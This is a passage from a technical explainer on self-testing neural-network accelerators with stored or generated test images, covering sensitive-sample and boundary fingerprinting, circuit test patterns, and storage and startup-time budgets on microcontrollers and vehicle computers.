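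In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the 50 selected images were good at detecting tiny changes but poor at separating moderate damage from severe damage. The researchers simulated random variation in the weights of LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits. The mildest variation lowered its accuracy from 99.04% to 99.01%, or three more errors in 10,000 digits. At the severe end, increasing the variation from 0.3 to 0.4 on their scale lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 91.7%, which more than doubled the number of errors. Yet the average change in the scores of the selected images rose only from 0.108 to 0.126.

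High detection rates therefore need careful interpretation. Checking for a changed label on at least one of the 50 images detected 57% of the altered LeNet-5 networks and 67% of those in a second experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures, averaged over all levels of variation. Comparing scores detected more networks, but many of those it detected had lost almost no accuracy.

In-memory computing chips multiply inside the memory that stores the weights. Small manufacturing differences make some chips less accurate, so factories need to know each chip's accuracy. In *Efficient Low Cost Alternative Testing of Analog Crossbar Arrays*, Ma, Saha and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from 300 of the 10,000 pictures in a test set. They wanted varied pictures rather than sensitive ones, so they ran all the pictures on simulated chips, grouped those that tended to succeed or fail on the same chips, and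 took one from each group.

A separate statistical model then learned to predict a chip's accuracy from its outputs for the 300 images. In one example with a required accuracy of 86%, any chip with a predicted accuracy between 83% and 89% had to run the full set because the prediction was too uncertain. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average number of images per chip by a factor of 4.2, which implies that about one chip in five still needed all 10,000. When some chips also had permanent defects, 4.6% of the chips were bad but passed at first, until the model had learned from more examples.

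Saha, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing of Compute-in-Memory Based CNNs Using Probabilistic Test Acceptance Limits*, did away with the prediction model. One of their methods shows a chip random images and updates its estimated accuracy after each one. If the chip has classified a share *p* of the first *t* images correctly, the likely range for its true accuracy is

*p* ± *m* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*t*]

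where *m* sets how cautious the test is. The test stops when the whole range lies above or below the required accuracy, so very good and very bad chips need few images. A second method puts the images in a fixed order, chosen on 500 simulated chips so that accuracy on the first few images is as close as possible to accuracy on the full set. Another 500 chips show how large the remaining error can be.

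In a trial with 1,000 further simulated chips, Saha and colleagues counted both bad chips that passed and good chips that failed. These are the average numbers of images per chip for VGG-16 when the two kinds of mistake together affected 0.3% of chips:

| Required accuracy | Fixed order | Random order | Method of Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.71% | 973 | 1,313 | 4,258 |
| 81.71% | 407 | 856 | 1,861 |

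The best order reduced the number of images needed by only 26% to 52% compared with a random order. Careful selection can reduce a test for changes to a couple of dozen images, but judging accuracy this reliably still took hundreds. A device with room for only 20 images should use them to detect changes and leave accuracy measurements to a workshop or the maker.

### Putting a set together

The maker of the example camera can start with several thousand pictures of signs and run them through the final network on the final hardware. The maker should then drop any image whose top two scores are so close that its label could change on a healthy device, and pick the remaining images with the flattest scores. The studies by Meng and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, and noise couldn't have caused any because a simulated digital network repeats its outputs exactly.

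The 20 flattest images overall could be mostly blurred speed-limit signs, which might miss a fault that affects only stop signs. The experiments offer little guidance here, since most used CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, with only ten classes, and spread the faults across the whole network. It is safer to rank images separately within each class and pick ones whose second most likely classes differ, so that the set covers many boundaries. If confusing two signs would be dangerous, the maker should include images from both sides of the boundary between them.

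Next, the maker should damage copies of the final network with new fault maps, including some that affect a single class, and compare how many faults the chosen set and a random set of the same size detect. If the chosen set doesn't detect clearly more, the selection has failed and the maker should find out why before shipping the set.

Some of the stored images should still be picked at random from each class, because the calculations of what a passed test proves apply only to random images. Keeping the random and borderline images separate also makes an alarm easier to interpret. If the network's outputs have changed only on borderline images, the camera could rerun the test and ask for service. If they have also changed on several random images, it should switch off sign recognition.

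## Making images that react to small changes

Selecting test images limits the maker to the pictures in a collection. A computer can instead adjust an image pixel by pixel until the network's output for it depends strongly on the weights. Most of these methods require the maker to have access to the weights, but the device only has to run the network on the finished image.

### Measuring how much an output depends on the weights

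*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) calls such images sensitive samples. The paper proposes them for customers who upload a network to a cloud company and want to check that nobody has altered it. The same calculation works for a network on a device.

Let *fᵢ(W, x)* be the probability that a network with weights *W* gives to class *i* for image *x*. If the weights change by a small amount Δ*W*, the probability becomes approximately

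*fᵢ(W + ΔW, x)* ≈ *fᵢ(W, x)* + *gᵢ* · Δ*W*

Here *gᵢ* is the gradient, a list of the rates at which the probability changes with each weight. The dot means multiplying each rate by the change in its weight and adding the products.

The maker doesn't know Δ*W* in advance. If the change is equally likely to go in any direction, the average of (*gᵢ* · Δ*W*)² is proportional to |*gᵢ*|², the sum of the squared rates. Adding this up over all classes gives the sensitivity that He and colleagues maximise:

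*S(x)* = |*g*₁|² + |*g*₂|² + … + |*gᵣ*|²

where *r* is the number of classes. An attacker's change does have a particular direction, so an image with a high *S* can still miss it if the effects of the changed weights happen to cancel.

The two-sign network from the previous section, with its score gap of 2*a* − 3*b*, shows which images have high sensitivity. The usual formula converts the gap into the probability of a 60, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), and the sensitivity is then 2[*p*(1 − *p*)]²(*a*² + *b*²).

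| Image | Gap | Probability of 60 | Sensitivity *S* | Change in probability if the weight on *a* falls from 2 to 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 60 (*a* = 4, *b* = 1) | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.0015 | −0.008 |
| Borderline 60 (*a* = 1.6, *b* = 1) | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.44 | −0.080 |

The borderline image is about 290 times as sensitive by this measure. The approximation predicts a change of −0.079 for it, very close to the true value.

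### Searching for a sensitive image

He and colleagues start from an ordinary picture and repeat these steps:

1. Calculate how *S* would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases *S*.
3. Reset any pixel value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255.
4. Stop after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the picture has moved too far from the original.

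In their experiments, *S* covered only the last layer's weights, because every attack they knew of changed that layer. A change to an earlier layer can still affect the output, but the search doesn't look for images that reveal it. A maker worried about faults throughout the network could include more layers, but this would take more computing.

Limiting how much each image can change keeps the test images looking natural, so a dishonest cloud company can't easily pick them out. During the search, sensitivity rose as the images became less like the originals, so the limit also reduces sensitivity somewhat. A device maker who doesn't need to disguise the images can relax it.

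For a single-layer face recogniser, the search made the pictures brighter, with many pixels at the maximum. This was predictable, because the effect of changing a weight in such a network is proportional to the value of the pixel it multiplies. Brighter pixels therefore make the output more sensitive to weight changes.

### Covering more neurons with several images

A single sensitive image leaves part of the network untested, because inactive neurons keep some weights from affecting the output. He et al. therefore generated 100 candidate images and chose a few that together activated as many neurons as possible.

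They chose the images with the neuron-coverage procedure from the previous section. If three candidates would add four, eight and three new neurons, for example, the procedure selects the second one next. This shortcut doesn't always find the best set, but checking every possible set would take far too long. In one example, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons (80.5%) in a face-recognition network.

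Neuron coverage performed badly in Meng and Yang's comparison when used alone to select images. Here it is used only to choose among images that are already sensitive. Compared with picking sensitive images at random, it increased the detection rate for one altered traffic-sign network by 15% with one image and 7% with two.

### Detecting a backdoor and other altered weights

The main experiment used VGG-Face, a 16-layer face recogniser with 74.8% accuracy. He and colleagues gave it a backdoor that worked on every face with the trigger, then tested it with sensitive images without the trigger. They also altered two copies of a traffic-sign network to misread stop signs, and reduced the precision of a CIFAR-10 network's weights from 32 bits to 8. The table shows the share of tests in which at least one image received a different label.

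| Alteration | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser with a backdoor | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop signs misread as 100 km/h signs | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights reduced from 32 to 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

The face-recognition figures are averages over 10,000 repetitions, but the paper lists only one backdoored network. The figures measure how reliably the method produced images that exposed this backdoor, and are weak evidence of what share of all backdoors it would expose.

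Ordinary images did much worse. For the network that misread stop signs as any other sign, two ordinary images detected the change only 10.6% of the time. That corresponds to a change rate of about 5.5% per image, so a test would need 54 random images to detect the change 95% of the time. He and colleagues also tested face pictures altered by random noise, rotation or distortion. These detected the backdoor more often than unaltered pictures, but less often than sensitive images.

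Comparing more detailed outputs reduced the number of images needed. For the face-recognition backdoor, one image was enough for 100% detection if the test compared the three highest-ranked labels, or all the class probabilities to two decimal places. With one decimal place, the rate was 99.8%. But extra digits can be useless if they are always the same. In the reduced-precision network, most top probabilities rounded to 100%, and with two images, comparing them to two decimal places detected the change 69.9% of the time, while comparing labels detected it 84.7% of the time.

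When He and colleagues added random noise to 1% of the weights in the single-layer face recogniser, they detected more than 95% of the changes. A later version of the work, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019), reports a detection rate above 99.95% across the attacks tested.

### Why the test doesn't need the trigger

The search for sensitive images uses only the healthy network, so the maker needs no information about the backdoor or its trigger. The test detects side effects that the altered weights have on images without the trigger, and these occur more often with sensitive images than with ordinary pictures.

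As with any stored-image test, the maker needs a trusted original network. Sensitive images can't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the maker recorded the reference answers, so a maker who buys a trained network has to check it for backdoors another way.

Sensitive images also miss hardware Trojans that are inactive during the test and backdoors of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved possible. Zecheng He and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change how the cloud company runs the network rather than the network itself.

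### The argument for zero false alarms

He and colleagues report no false alarms, reasoning that a healthy network always produces the same output for the same image. On some devices, however, the output can vary because of the rounding differences and analogue noise described earlier.

Generated images are especially prone to this problem because the search pushes them towards decision boundaries, so they need the same minimum gap between the top two scores as selected images. The maker should also round the pixels to the format the device will store before recording reference answers, since rounding may undo the small adjustments that made the image sensitive.

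After each update to the network, the method of He and colleagues requires new sensitive images as well as new reference answers.

### Later images aimed at decision boundaries

A high *S* means that the output probabilities change easily, but the label changes only if the image crosses a boundary. More recent methods search for boundaries directly. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (2024) maximises −Σ *p* ln *p* over the *K* most likely classes, which pushes each of their probabilities towards 1/*K* and moves the image to a point where several boundaries meet. There, a small change in almost any direction can change the label.

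*SDBF* (2025) looks for steep boundaries, where the top class scores are both large and nearly equal. Large scores help because weight changes often shift a score in proportion to its size. If a fault reduces one of two tied scores by 1%, it opens a gap of 0.5 when the scores are 50, but only 0.05 when they are 5.

In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with sensitive samples and with MiSentry, which searches for images that the original network and a set of altered copies label differently. They also tested PublicCheck, which checks networks remotely. They used three kinds of network, including a vision transformer, on three image collections. For each of the nine combinations, they made 30 altered networks and ran 500 generated and 500 ordinary images. The table gives the average share of images whose labels changed.

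| Alteration | Sensitive samples | Intersecting boundaries | Steep boundaries | MiSentry | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a trigger | 30.6% | 76.3% | 79.4% | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| At most five flipped bits | 0.03% | 47.2% | 48.0% | 10.0% | 2.3% |
| Slightly retrained last layer | 0.01% | 15.5% | 21.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| One chosen picture mislabelled | 18.9% | 13.2% | 19.0% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
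| Weights stored in 4 to 8 bits | 18.8% | 61.0% | 66.4% | 43.0% | 21.1% |
| Smallest 5% to 40% of weights removed | 9.7% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.1% | 11.6% |

If every backdoored network changed labels at the average rate, a 95% chance of detection would take two steep-boundary images, nine sensitive samples or about 45 ordinary images. For the flipped bits, it would take five steep-boundary images, about 130 ordinary images or about 10,000 sensitive samples. Networks with below-average change rates would need more images.

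The poor results for sensitive samples are surprising given the near-perfect detection in 2018. Part of the reason may be that the version Hoque and colleagues tested measures changes in the logarithms of the probabilities. In the two-sign example, using logarithms for both classes makes the clear image about nine times as sensitive as the borderline one, because the tiny probability of the losing class changes by a large proportion. But the clear image's label is much harder to change. A search that uses logarithms may therefore produce images whose scores change a lot while their labels stay the same.

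Boundary images are the better choice for a test that compares only labels. Sensitive samples did worse than ordinary images in four of the six rows, so generated images, like selected ones, need to be checked against altered copies of the final network. Hoque and colleagues also found that someone who controls the network can often recognise generated test images and return the answers a healthy network would give.

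### Testing with a single image

Ahmed and Tahoori designed their one-image test for accelerators that compute inside memory. They adjust an image until the healthy network's class scores have a mean *μ* of 0 and a standard deviation *σ* of 1 across all classes. One way to do this is to minimise

*μ*² + (1 − *σ*)²

The search can start from random noise or from a stock photograph, so it doesn't need the training data. The altered photographs look identical to the originals.

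During the test, the device runs the image, calculates the mean and standard deviation of its scores, and works out the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two bell curves, one with those values and one with the healthy values of 0 and 1:

*D* = ln(1/*σ*) + (*σ*² + *μ*²)/2 − 1/2

It raises an alarm if *D* reaches a threshold. For example, if the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises to 1.01, *D* is about 0.0001. Since the healthy values are always 0 and 1, the device doesn't have to store reference scores.

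Ahmed and Tahoori tested six image classifiers with 18 to 201 layers, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tested two networks that label individual pixels, one of them for brain scans. For each noise level or fault rate, they simulated 1,000 damaged chips:

- With random variation in the weights, the test detected every damaged chip in all but one setting, where it detected 99.9%.
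- With random flips in 0.02% of the weight bits, it detected between 98.6% and 99.9% of damaged classifiers and all the damaged pixel-labelling networks.
- With flips in 0.1% of the bits, it detected all of them.

Even 0.02% amounts to nearly 19,000 flipped bits in the 18-layer network, so the results don't show that the test can detect a change of just one bit. Ahmed and Tahoori did not test any Trojans or backdoors.

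Lowering the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.0000001 raised detection to 100% at three low fault rates, but the paper does not report how often healthy chips would fail the test. At the lower threshold, a shift of about 0.03% in the standard deviation is enough to trigger an alarm. The simulations assumed that the circuits that convert analogue signals to numbers work perfectly, and ordinary noise on a real chip might well cause shifts of that size.

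The formula also ignores which class has which score. If a Trojan swapped the scores for stop signs and 60 km/h signs, the mean and standard deviation would stay the same and the network would pass the test. Also storing the expected label would take one extra byte and catch some of these swaps, provided that the label scores clearly higher than the others.

The storage figure of 0.0123 MB, or 12,288 bytes, is for a 32-by-32 colour image with 32 bits per value. At the same precision, a 224-by-224 image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, would take 49 times as much, and the example camera's test image would take 27,648 bytes. Ahmed and Tahoori based the figure on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, although they recommend at least 20 for a reliable mean and standard deviation. The example camera's 43 classes would be enough.

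### Images that carry circuit tests

A sensitive image reacts to altered weights but may not reveal a particular faulty wire in the accelerator. An image test library is a set of images whose pixels are test patterns for specific circuits. In *Image Test Libraries for the on-line self-test of functional units in GPUs*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) built such images for the multipliers in a graphics processor (GPU) to detect stuck-at faults, in which a wire always carries a 0 or always a 1.

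Suppose the lowest bit of a multiplier's result is stuck at 0. Multiplying a pixel value of 3 by a weight of 5 should give 15 but gives 14, which reveals the fault. If the weight is 6, every correct product is even and no pixel value can reveal it. The images therefore have to bring suitable pixels and weights together in the same multiplier. The method has three steps:

1. Trace which multiplier handles each combination of pixel and weight in the network's first layer.
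2. Use a standard program for generating circuit tests to find pixel values that expose faults, keeping the network's weights fixed.
3. Put each value at a position in an image where the intended multiplier will combine it with the intended weight. If no suitable position is free, start another image.

For ResNet-20 on a GPU with 128 cores, the method produced six images that exposed an average of 94.74% of the stuck-at faults in each multiplier. Six ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures exposed about 85%, as did six random images, while six checkerboard patterns exposed about 81%. DenseNet-121 needed eight of the method's images to reach 95.46%.

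The six images took 0.35 milliseconds to run. They needed 74 kB of storage, and their reference data brought the total to 467 kB. The reference data is the first layer's output when the network is healthy. The device compares this output instead of the label because later layers could hide the error. For one multiplier, Ruospo and colleagues checked that every fault the images exposed also changed the first layer's output.

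These figures come from simulations that combined the GPU's layout with an open-source multiplier design, so they may not match the real chip exactly. The images also depend on how the software divides the work among the cores. Ruospo and colleagues modified the software to make this division predictable, but a later update that changed it could send the patterns to the wrong multipliers.

The fixed weights limit what any test of this kind can expose. *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, which feeds test inputs directly into an accelerator, found that most of the faults it missed were inside multipliers, on paths that the constant weights never activated. Its test circuits add 3% to the accelerator's area, and testing takes four extra clock cycles for each block of weights.

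In *Software-based test images for in-field fault detection of hardware accelerators*, Perlo (2024) made a test image for a small processor with one multiplier, running an 8-bit version of LeNet-5 for handwritten digits. Perlo placed 21 circuit test patterns in the 1,024-byte image and adjusted the remaining pixels until all ten classes were almost equally likely. An error in the multiplier could then easily change the predicted class.

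The patterns covered 86.16% of the multiplier's stuck-at faults. In a separate simulation of 3,216 faults through the whole network, 93.22% changed the predicted label, so a device could use this test without access to the network's inner layers. The method may be especially suited to small processors. The one tested here sends every multiplication through the same circuit, so a fault has many chances to affect the answer, whereas a fault in one of a GPU's 128 multipliers affects only part of the work.

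Neither Ruospo and colleagues nor Perlo tested Trojans.

### Other ways to make test images

Porsia and colleagues survey several other approaches, including adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures with small changes that make a network misclassify them. The changes usually push a picture just over a decision boundary, so altering the network's weights is also likely to change its output for that picture. In a 2019 test, W. Li and colleagues used 1,024 such images and detected at least 99% of networks with simulated memory faults when they compared class scores. Most later methods need far fewer images.

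Bayesian optimisation needs no gradients, so it suits a maker who can simulate an accelerator but can't calculate gradients through it. It tries an image, measures how much the outputs of several faulty accelerators differ from the healthy output, and uses the results so far to choose the next image. Once an image detects some of the faults, the search moves on to the others. Chaudhuri and colleagues detected 90% of faults in the bits that set a number's sign and scale with 10 or 11 images, but only 30% of faults in the less significant bits.

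Evolutionary search keeps the images that reveal the most faults and creates new candidates from them. Turco and colleagues used it to find images that detect bit flips that rarely affect a network's output, and 50 images detected more than 75% of these flips. Kundu and Basu trained a second network to generate test images. Their 30 images detected 40% of damaged networks when the top bit was wrong in 0.025% of the weights, and 100% when it was wrong in 0.4%.

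Q. Liu and colleagues combined 50 selected images with 10 generated ones. They adjusted the generated images until a healthy copy of the network gave all classes nearly equal probabilities and a faulty copy strongly favoured one class. The fault used in the search therefore changes the scores greatly, but other faults may change them less.

Chen and Chakrabarty put a mark on 10,000 pictures and trained the network to give these pictures particular answers that small weight changes would disrupt. The marked pictures act as a checksum, and the mark works like the trigger of a harmless backdoor. When 0.1% to 2% of the bits were faulty, accuracy on the marked pictures fell by an average of 72% to 89% of its fault-free value, depending on the network and the type of fault. The method requires retraining, so a company can't use it on a network it isn't allowed to modify.

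The table below collects these results, but its detection rates are not comparable across different faults or attacks. Kundu and Basu's rate rose from 40% to 100% with the same number of images only because more weights were wrong. The rates also count different things, such as damaged networks, individual circuit faults or single images whose labels changed. To rank the methods, a maker has to run them on the same network with the same alterations, as Hoque and colleagues did.

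| Method | Images | Output compared | Fault or attack tested | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples (He and colleagues) | 1 / 2 / 3 | Label | Backdoor in one face recogniser | 94.1% / 99.8% / 100% |
| Sensitive samples (Hoque and colleagues) | 1 | Label | Backdoors in nine combinations of network and image collection | 30.6% on average |
| Steep-boundary images (Hoque and colleagues) | 1 | Label | The same backdoors | 79.4% on average |
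| One-image test (Ahmed and Tahoori) | 1 | Mean and standard deviation of class scores | Random flips in 0.02% of weight bits, ImageNet classifiers | 98.6–99.9% |
| Image test library (Ruospo and colleagues) | 6 | First layer's output | Stuck-at faults in GPU multipliers | 94.7% |
| Image test library (Perlo) | 1 | Label | Stuck-at faults in a small processor's multiplier | 93.2% |
| Adversarial images | 1,024 | Class scores | Simulated permanent and temporary memory faults | 99–100% |
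| Bayesian optimisation | 10–11 | Label | Stuck-at faults in sign and scale bits | 90% |
| Evolutionary search | 50 | Class scores | Flips in sign and less significant bits | Over 75% |
| Images from a second network | 30 | Label | Top-bit flips in 0.025% / 0.4% of weights | 40% / 100% |
| Trained checksum images | 10,000 | Accuracy on marked images | Simulated memory faults | 99.3%, according to Ahmed and Tahoori |

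## Fitting the test into memory and startup time

The device has to store the test images and run its network on them, no matter how the maker finds them. The number of images it can use depends on how much memory its software leaves free and how long it may take to start.

### Calculating storage and time

For *n* test images, the two budgets are

storage = *n* × (bytes per image + bytes per reference answer)

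time = loading + *n* × inference time + comparison

Inference time is how long the network takes to process one image. Loading means copying the weights and images to where the accelerator can use them. The device loads the weights for normal work anyway, so a startup test increases loading time only by the time needed to copy the images. Comparing a few hundred labels takes negligible time.

An uncompressed colour image takes 3 bytes per pixel, so each of the example camera's images takes 48 × 48 × 3 = 6,912 bytes, plus 1 byte for its reference label. The 299 random images that detect a change rate of 1% with 95% probability need 2.1 MB and 0.6 seconds of inference. A 10,000-image test set would need 69 MB and 20 seconds. Larger images quickly use up more storage:

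| Image size in pixels | One image | 299 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 bytes | 0.9 MB | 31 MB |
| 48 × 48 (example camera) | 6,912 bytes | 2.1 MB | 69 MB |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 bytes | 45 MB | 1.5 GB |
| 1920 × 1080 (full HD) | 6.2 MB | 1.9 GB | 62 GB |
| 3840 × 2160 (4K) | 24.9 MB | 7.4 GB | 249 GB |

Reference labels add almost nothing to these figures, but the output of an inner layer can take more space than the image itself. Inner-layer references for the example camera would take about 37,000 bytes per image, or 11 MB for all 299 images.

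Larger images also take longer to read. Reading 299 images of 224 by 224 pixels from flash memory at 300 MB per second takes 0.15 seconds, while reading 299 full-HD frames takes about 6 seconds. If the device reads the next image while the accelerator processes the current one, the test takes about as long as the slower of the two steps.

### Which budget runs out first

Millar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs*, measured several microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip), mostly running at 100 MHz. One of them, the MAX78000, has a built-in accelerator and 512 KB of flash. A network that sorts 32-by-32 pictures into 100 classes takes up 425 KB, leaving room for 28 uncompressed test images. After loading the weights, the chip needs about 3 milliseconds per image, so it could run all 28 in about 0.11 seconds, including loading. Storage therefore limits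 the number of test images. A pass on 28 random images would rule out only change rates above about 10%, at 95% confidence.

Time is the tighter limit on another chip in the same study, NXP's MCXN947. It has four times as much flash, enough for about 525 test images alongside the same network, but takes 13 milliseconds per image, so running them all would take about 7 seconds.

Time is even tighter on a microcontroller without an accelerator. STMicroelectronics' *STM32Cube.AI model performances* lists MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, as taking 132 milliseconds per 128-by-128 image on the STM32H7A3. The newer STM32N6, which has an accelerator, runs a 224-by-224 version in 20.7 milliseconds. It keeps the weights in a separate flash chip, so the device maker can buy a larger one to make room for test images.

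NVIDIA's Orin processor is a reasonable example for a vehicle computer, since NVIDIA also uses it in a platform for self-driving cars. NVIDIA lists 64 GB of flash for the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer module with this processor. The slowest of three results for the module in NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* is 1,538 images per second with ResNet-50, a widely used classifier for 224-by-224 images.

The table assumes the test may take one second. The storage figures are upper limits, because a real product also has other software to store.

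| Device | Image size | Images that fit in storage | Images it can run in one second | Runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32H7A3, no accelerator | 128 × 128 | About 30 | 7 | Time |
| MAX78000, with accelerator | 32 × 32 | 28 | About 300 | Storage |
| MCXN947, with accelerator | 32 × 32 | About 525 | About 75 | Time |
| STM32N6, with accelerator | 224 × 224 | Depends on the flash chip | 48 | Time, if 7.2 MB is free |
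| Jetson AGX Orin | 224 × 224 | About 425,000 | 1,538 | Time |

The vehicle computer could run 299 of these images in 0.2 seconds, and all 10,000 images of a large test set in 6.5 seconds. But many vehicle networks process much larger pictures. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025), in *MLPerf Automotive*, set a rate of 15 frames per second, which they considered achievable, for two networks that process 4K images. At that rate, 299 test frames would take about 20 seconds. Shojaei and colleagues also note that the peak speeds of vehicle chips range from 5 to 1,000 trillion operations per second, so a maker should measure inference time on the actual product.

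If a device switches between networks, loading the weights can take longer than inference. On the MAX78000, loading the weights and classifying one image takes 29.6 milliseconds, of which loading takes 26.5. Loading the weights once and running all 28 test images would take about 0.11 seconds. Reloading them for each image would take 0.83 seconds and could remove the corruption that the test is meant to find.

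Battery-powered devices also have an energy budget, but the test rarely strains it on a good accelerator. Based on power measurements by Millar and colleagues, processing the 28 images on the MAX78000 would use about 5 millijoules, less than the chip uses in half a second of idling. The STM32H7A3 uses 19 millijoules to process a single image with MobileNet v2.

### Startup limits and test intervals

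US law, under eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, requires a car's rear-view picture to appear within 2.0 seconds of the driver selecting reverse. The official test begins with the system powered off. The tester opens and closes the driver's door, starts the car and selects reverse between 4.0 and 6.0 seconds after opening the door. If the tester selects reverse at 4.0 seconds, the picture must appear within 6.0 seconds of the door opening.

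Starting the computer may take up much of this time. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a system that combines images from several cameras into a view around the car. With the company's standard software, it took about 25 seconds to start. After optimisation, it showed its first picture in about 2.6 seconds. If a rear-view system started this quickly and began starting up when the door opened, it would have 3.4 seconds left for a self-test. If it began only when the driver started the car, it might have no time left for one.

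The rule applies to the picture on the screen, not to a neural network that looks for people in it. The maker can therefore show the picture first, run the self-test in the background and turn on the automatic warnings once the network has passed. Only a device that can't show the picture and run the test at the same time has to fit the test into the 3.4 seconds.

Other vehicles have different limits. In a Texas Instruments support forum question, *TDA4 Wake-Up Time Optimization*, a developer reports that a truck system must be working within 6 seconds of ignition to meet a regulation. A 2.6-second start would also leave 3.4 seconds.

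For faults that begin while the device is running, the time limit is the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the earliest harm it could cause. This interval depends on what the device controls. *Permanent fault detection for imaging and vision hardware accelerators* (2023), a US patent, proposes running a self-test once per interval and suggests an interval of 100 to 200 milliseconds for vehicles. The table shows how many images the accelerator can process within each limit if it does nothing else.

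| Time available | Example camera | STM32N6 with 224 × 224 images | Computer running 15 4K frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 seconds at startup | 1,700 | 164 | 51 |
| 200 milliseconds | 100 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 milliseconds | 50 | 4 | 1 |

In practice, fewer images fit into the shorter intervals, because the device also has to process live pictures and react to an alarm. A fault may also begin just after the image that would reveal it has run, in which case the device won't detect it until the next test. The designer therefore needs

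time between test starts + test duration + reaction time ≤ fault-tolerant interval

Suppose the example camera has an interval of 100 milliseconds, needs 20 milliseconds to switch off sign recognition and takes another 20 milliseconds to test itself with ten images. It would have to start a test every 60 milliseconds and spend a third of the accelerator's time on tests. Rerunning a failed test before reacting would take another 20 milliseconds, so the camera would have to start a test every 40 milliseconds and spend half the accelerator's time on tests.

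Such a tight schedule makes sense if the car brakes in response to the signs. If the car only displays the speed limit, the camera can test itself more slowly, with more images.

### Making the images smaller

Compression saves the most storage for the least trouble. If a format such as JPEG reduced the example camera's images to a tenth of their size, 299 of them would take 0.2 MB instead of 2.1 MB. But JPEG changes the pixel values slightly, which can change the network's answer, so the maker has to record the reference answers from the decompressed images. The decoder should also stay the same, because a healthy device might fail the test on borderline images if a software update installed a decoder that rounds differently.

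Sensitive images need another check after lossy compression, which may remove the detail that made them sensitive. This is especially likely for generated images, whose sensitivity can depend on small changes to individual pixels. If the decompressed images no longer reveal simulated faults, the maker can use a lossless format, which saves less space but preserves every pixel.

Compression delays detection only by the time it takes to decompress the images. Decompressing 299 images at 1 millisecond each would add about 0.3 seconds, or almost nothing if the main processor decompresses one image while the accelerator runs the network on another.

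Lowering the resolution of the images is riskier, but it saves space and can also shorten inference. Halving an image's width and height cuts its storage to a quarter. STMicroelectronics lists two versions of a network that finds people in pictures. On the STM32N6, the version for 256-by-256 images takes 35.6 milliseconds, and the one for 320-by-320 images takes 47.1. The smaller image needs 36% less storage but only 24% less time.

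However, a device that uses the larger version for live pictures should also test itself with that version. The smaller one may divide the work differently among the accelerator's circuits and use different parts of its memory, so it could miss a fault that affects live pictures. The device should enlarge the stored image to the normal input size before running the network on it. Keeping the stored image small saves storage but no time. The maker should record the reference answers from the enlarged images.

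Enlarged images are also blurrier than live ones, so a fault in how the network processes fine detail may not change its outputs on them. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence that the device processes sharp images correctly.

### Spreading the test over time

The device can start work before it has run every image. The example camera could run its 20 most sensitive images and 10 random ones in 60 milliseconds at startup, and the rest while in use.

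If live pictures arrive 15 times a second, they are 67 milliseconds apart, and the camera needs only 2 milliseconds to process each one. Running one test image in each gap would take up 3% of the accelerator's time. The camera would run all 299 test images every 20 seconds, or 10,000 in 11 minutes. Unlike a startup test, testing between live pictures can also catch faults that appear only when the chip is warm.

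A computer that needs the full 67 milliseconds for each live frame has no idle time between frames, so every test frame delays or replaces a live one. MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive*, the results page for the vehicle benchmark, defines performance by the processing time that 99.9% of frames stay within. If a designer applied the same standard and let tests delay no more than one live frame in 1,000, the computer could run a test frame about every 67 seconds, and 299 test frames would take five and a half hours.

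If the device can be tested only at startup, it can rotate through the images in batches. With 30 images per start and two starts a day, the example camera would take five days to run all 299. Rotation shortens each startup test but doesn't reduce storage, unless the maker sends each new batch with its software updates.

The table compares these options for a lasting change that begins while the camera is running and shows up on only one of the 299 images.

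| Arrangement | Storage | Added startup time | Longest delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images at every start | 2.1 MB | 0.6 s | Until the next start |
| The same, compressed to a tenth | 0.2 MB | 0.6 s plus decompression | Until the next start |
| The same, at half width and height | 0.5 MB | 0.6 s plus enlargement | Until the next start |
| 30 images per start, in rotation | 2.1 MB | 0.06 s | About ten starts |
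| 30 images at startup, then one per live picture | 2.1 MB | 0.06 s | About 20 s |

The 2023 patent proposes a similar way of mixing stored frames, which it calls golden frames, with live ones. The device calculates a signature of its output for each golden frame and compares it with a stored value. The factory or a dealer loads the first golden frames, and the device can then add more by itself. If the device passes on two golden frames, the method treats it as healthy between those two tests, and the device may save a live frame from that period as a new golden frame.

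This gives the device test images from the roads where it operates, but the assumption is weak. If a fault changes 1% of the answers, two random golden frames will both pass 98% of the time. The device could then save a wrong answer as the reference, and later tests could accept a slow decline as normal. A maker who wants to use local images should send them to a healthy copy of the network for reference answers, and keep the factory images in the test. The patent proposes the design but isn't evidence that it detects faults reliably.

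### Adding test objects to live pictures

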